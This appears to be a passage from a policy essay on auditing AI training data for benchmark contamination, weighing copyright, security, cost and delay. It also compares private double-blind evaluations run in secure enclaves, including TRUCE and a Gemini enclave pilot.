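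Copyright lawsuits give developers a better reason to refuse audits. Suppose an auditor traces 12 leaked MATH problems to a pirated textbook. The audit log would record the file's name and location, and the publisher's lawyers could ask a court to order the log's release. If the developer had agreed to preserve the corpus for a year so that others could check the audit, it would also be preserving evidence the publisher could use against it.

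Authors and newspapers have obtained access to training data through the courts, so a developer can't keep its data from them just by refusing an audit. But they first have to sue and then find the relevant files, and an audit might save them some of that work. The auditor could reduce this risk by searching only for benchmark items and leaving the detailed log with the developer, though a court might still order the developer to produce it. The Illinois law exempts auditors' working papers from public-records requests when the state holds them, but a publisher would probably seek them from the developer or the auditor instead.

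Lawmakers could bar the use of audit records in copyright cases, but authors would reasonably object that this would hide evidence of infringement. There may be no good general solution until courts settle more of these cases. Until then, a developer that is unsure whether its training data is lawful will probably refuse an audit, even if contamination has not inflated its benchmark scores.

One objection to these audits is security, because every additional person with access to the corpus could leak it. But a contamination auditor doesn't need the model's weights. Losing those would be worse, because a thief could run the model immediately, while someone who stole the corpus would still have to pay to train a model on it. Users' messages and hazardous material in the corpus need protection, but remote searches would keep the auditor from seeing most of either.

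Preparing for an audit might even improve security. The EU Code requires developers to check training data for signs of tampering. A developer that had indexed its corpus for an auditor could also use the index to look for text that an attacker had planted.

**Cost.** An audit costing a few hundred thousand dollars would be a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing, but not for a start-up. Desai warns that an assurance process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market. A small developer could start by auditing its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, which is a common source of leaks and much cheaper to search than the full corpus.

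Delay may bother a large developer more. If an audit takes eight weeks and a rival releases a better model in the sixth, the audited score will be out of date before anyone reads it. But the developer could still release the model and its scores on time, marking the scores "not yet audited", just as public companies release unaudited quarterly results and audited annual ones. The EU Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations. A search of a corpus that the developer had already indexed might fit into that time if the access agreement was in place.

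Desai also worries that customers could mistake a favorable report with a narrow scope for a general endorsement. This could soon happen with benchmark scores, because a company that hires a safety auditor under the White House accord could truthfully advertise its independent auditor next to a table of scores that the auditor never checked.

Orr uses the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's phrase "transparency theater" for disclosures that are merely performative compliance. A contamination audit that searched one small dataset for exact copies would also be transparency theater, and could be worse than no audit if it persuaded buyers to stop running their own tests. Careful wording in the report helps, but most people who hear about an audit will never read the report. The risk of misleading them is a good reason to refuse to publish a weak audit, but not to avoid a thorough one.

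### Tests that developers never see

Keeping test questions private would avoid most of the objections above. A developer can't train on questions it never sees, so nobody has to search its data. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) proposes private tests because methods of detecting contamination are unreliable. It cites a review of published research which found that 42% of the papers examined may have leaked test data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 just by testing those models. The leaks involved about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks.

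But the developer also wants to keep its model secret. One solution is to give both the model and the questions to a third party that everyone trusts. Another is to run the test in a secure enclave. A third is a cryptographic protocol in which the two sides exchange scrambled messages and learn only the result. Rajore and colleagues compared all three on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a test of 5,153 questions.

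| Method | Time per question | Data sent for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.053 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
| Secure enclave | 0.054 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
| Cryptographic protocol | 12.3 seconds | About 199,000 gigabytes |

The enclave added about 1% to the running time, while the cryptographic protocol took roughly 230 times as long. The protocol also requires everyone to know the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret. The enclave is therefore the practical choice for now, although its users have to trust the hardware.

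Google DeepMind announced its enclave test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explicitly present it as a way to prevent benchmark contamination. Trask and colleagues describe the main test in their November paper. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, encrypted the prompts before sending them to the enclave, and its staff then decrypted and judged the answers.

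The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. They belonged to a reserve set that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

This pilot goes considerably further than a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, which ran the much older GPT-2 on five rows of data. It also shows that a leading developer will make some effort to get a score that outsiders can trust. But the paper describes the procedure without reporting Gemini's score, and it was written by people from the organizations that took part, so outsiders have not yet assessed the pilot.

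The pilot also required more trust in Google than the full design would. In that design, a developer can hide parts of its code only if software confirms that they use approved functions that can't send data out. Rewriting Gemini's code to meet this condition would have been too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some of it ran without inspection. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what software was running, and outsiders could not rebuild the exact version of the operating system.

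These problems look fixable. Larger models will need many linked chips instead of the single one in the pilot, and Trask and colleagues plan to work on this next. They found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. A contamination audit would have the same problem, probably worse, because it involves far more data.

Even a perfect double-blind test would leave several things unchecked:

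- **The developer's public scores.** A private maths test can show how good Model X is at those problems, but not how many MATH problems were in its training data.
- **Training on similar questions.** When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of the MuSR murder mysteries, its score rose about as much on the other half. If a private test follows the same recipe as a public one, training on the public questions could inflate both scores.
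- **The model's identity.** The evaluator needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. It could send some ordinary prompts to both and compare the answers.
- **Repeated attempts.** A developer could still test many versions and publish only the best score, so the evaluator should limit the number of attempts or publish all of the results.
- **The quality of the questions.** Outsiders can't spot wrong answers or badly written problems in a test they aren't allowed to read. Rajore and colleagues think private benchmarks need auditors of their own.

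For a business choosing between two new models, a good private test would usually be more useful than a contamination audit. It measures what the business wants to know, and the developer has fewer reasons to refuse it. An audit is more useful when people rely on the public score itself, such as to track progress over several years, or when they want to know whether a company trained on a test it said it hadn't.

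Private tests could also help decide which models to audit. If a model scored 90% on MATH but 72% on private problems of the same difficulty, that would be a strong reason to search its training data. If it scored 89% on the private problems, a search would be less urgent, although the MuSR result means a small gap can't rule out contamination.
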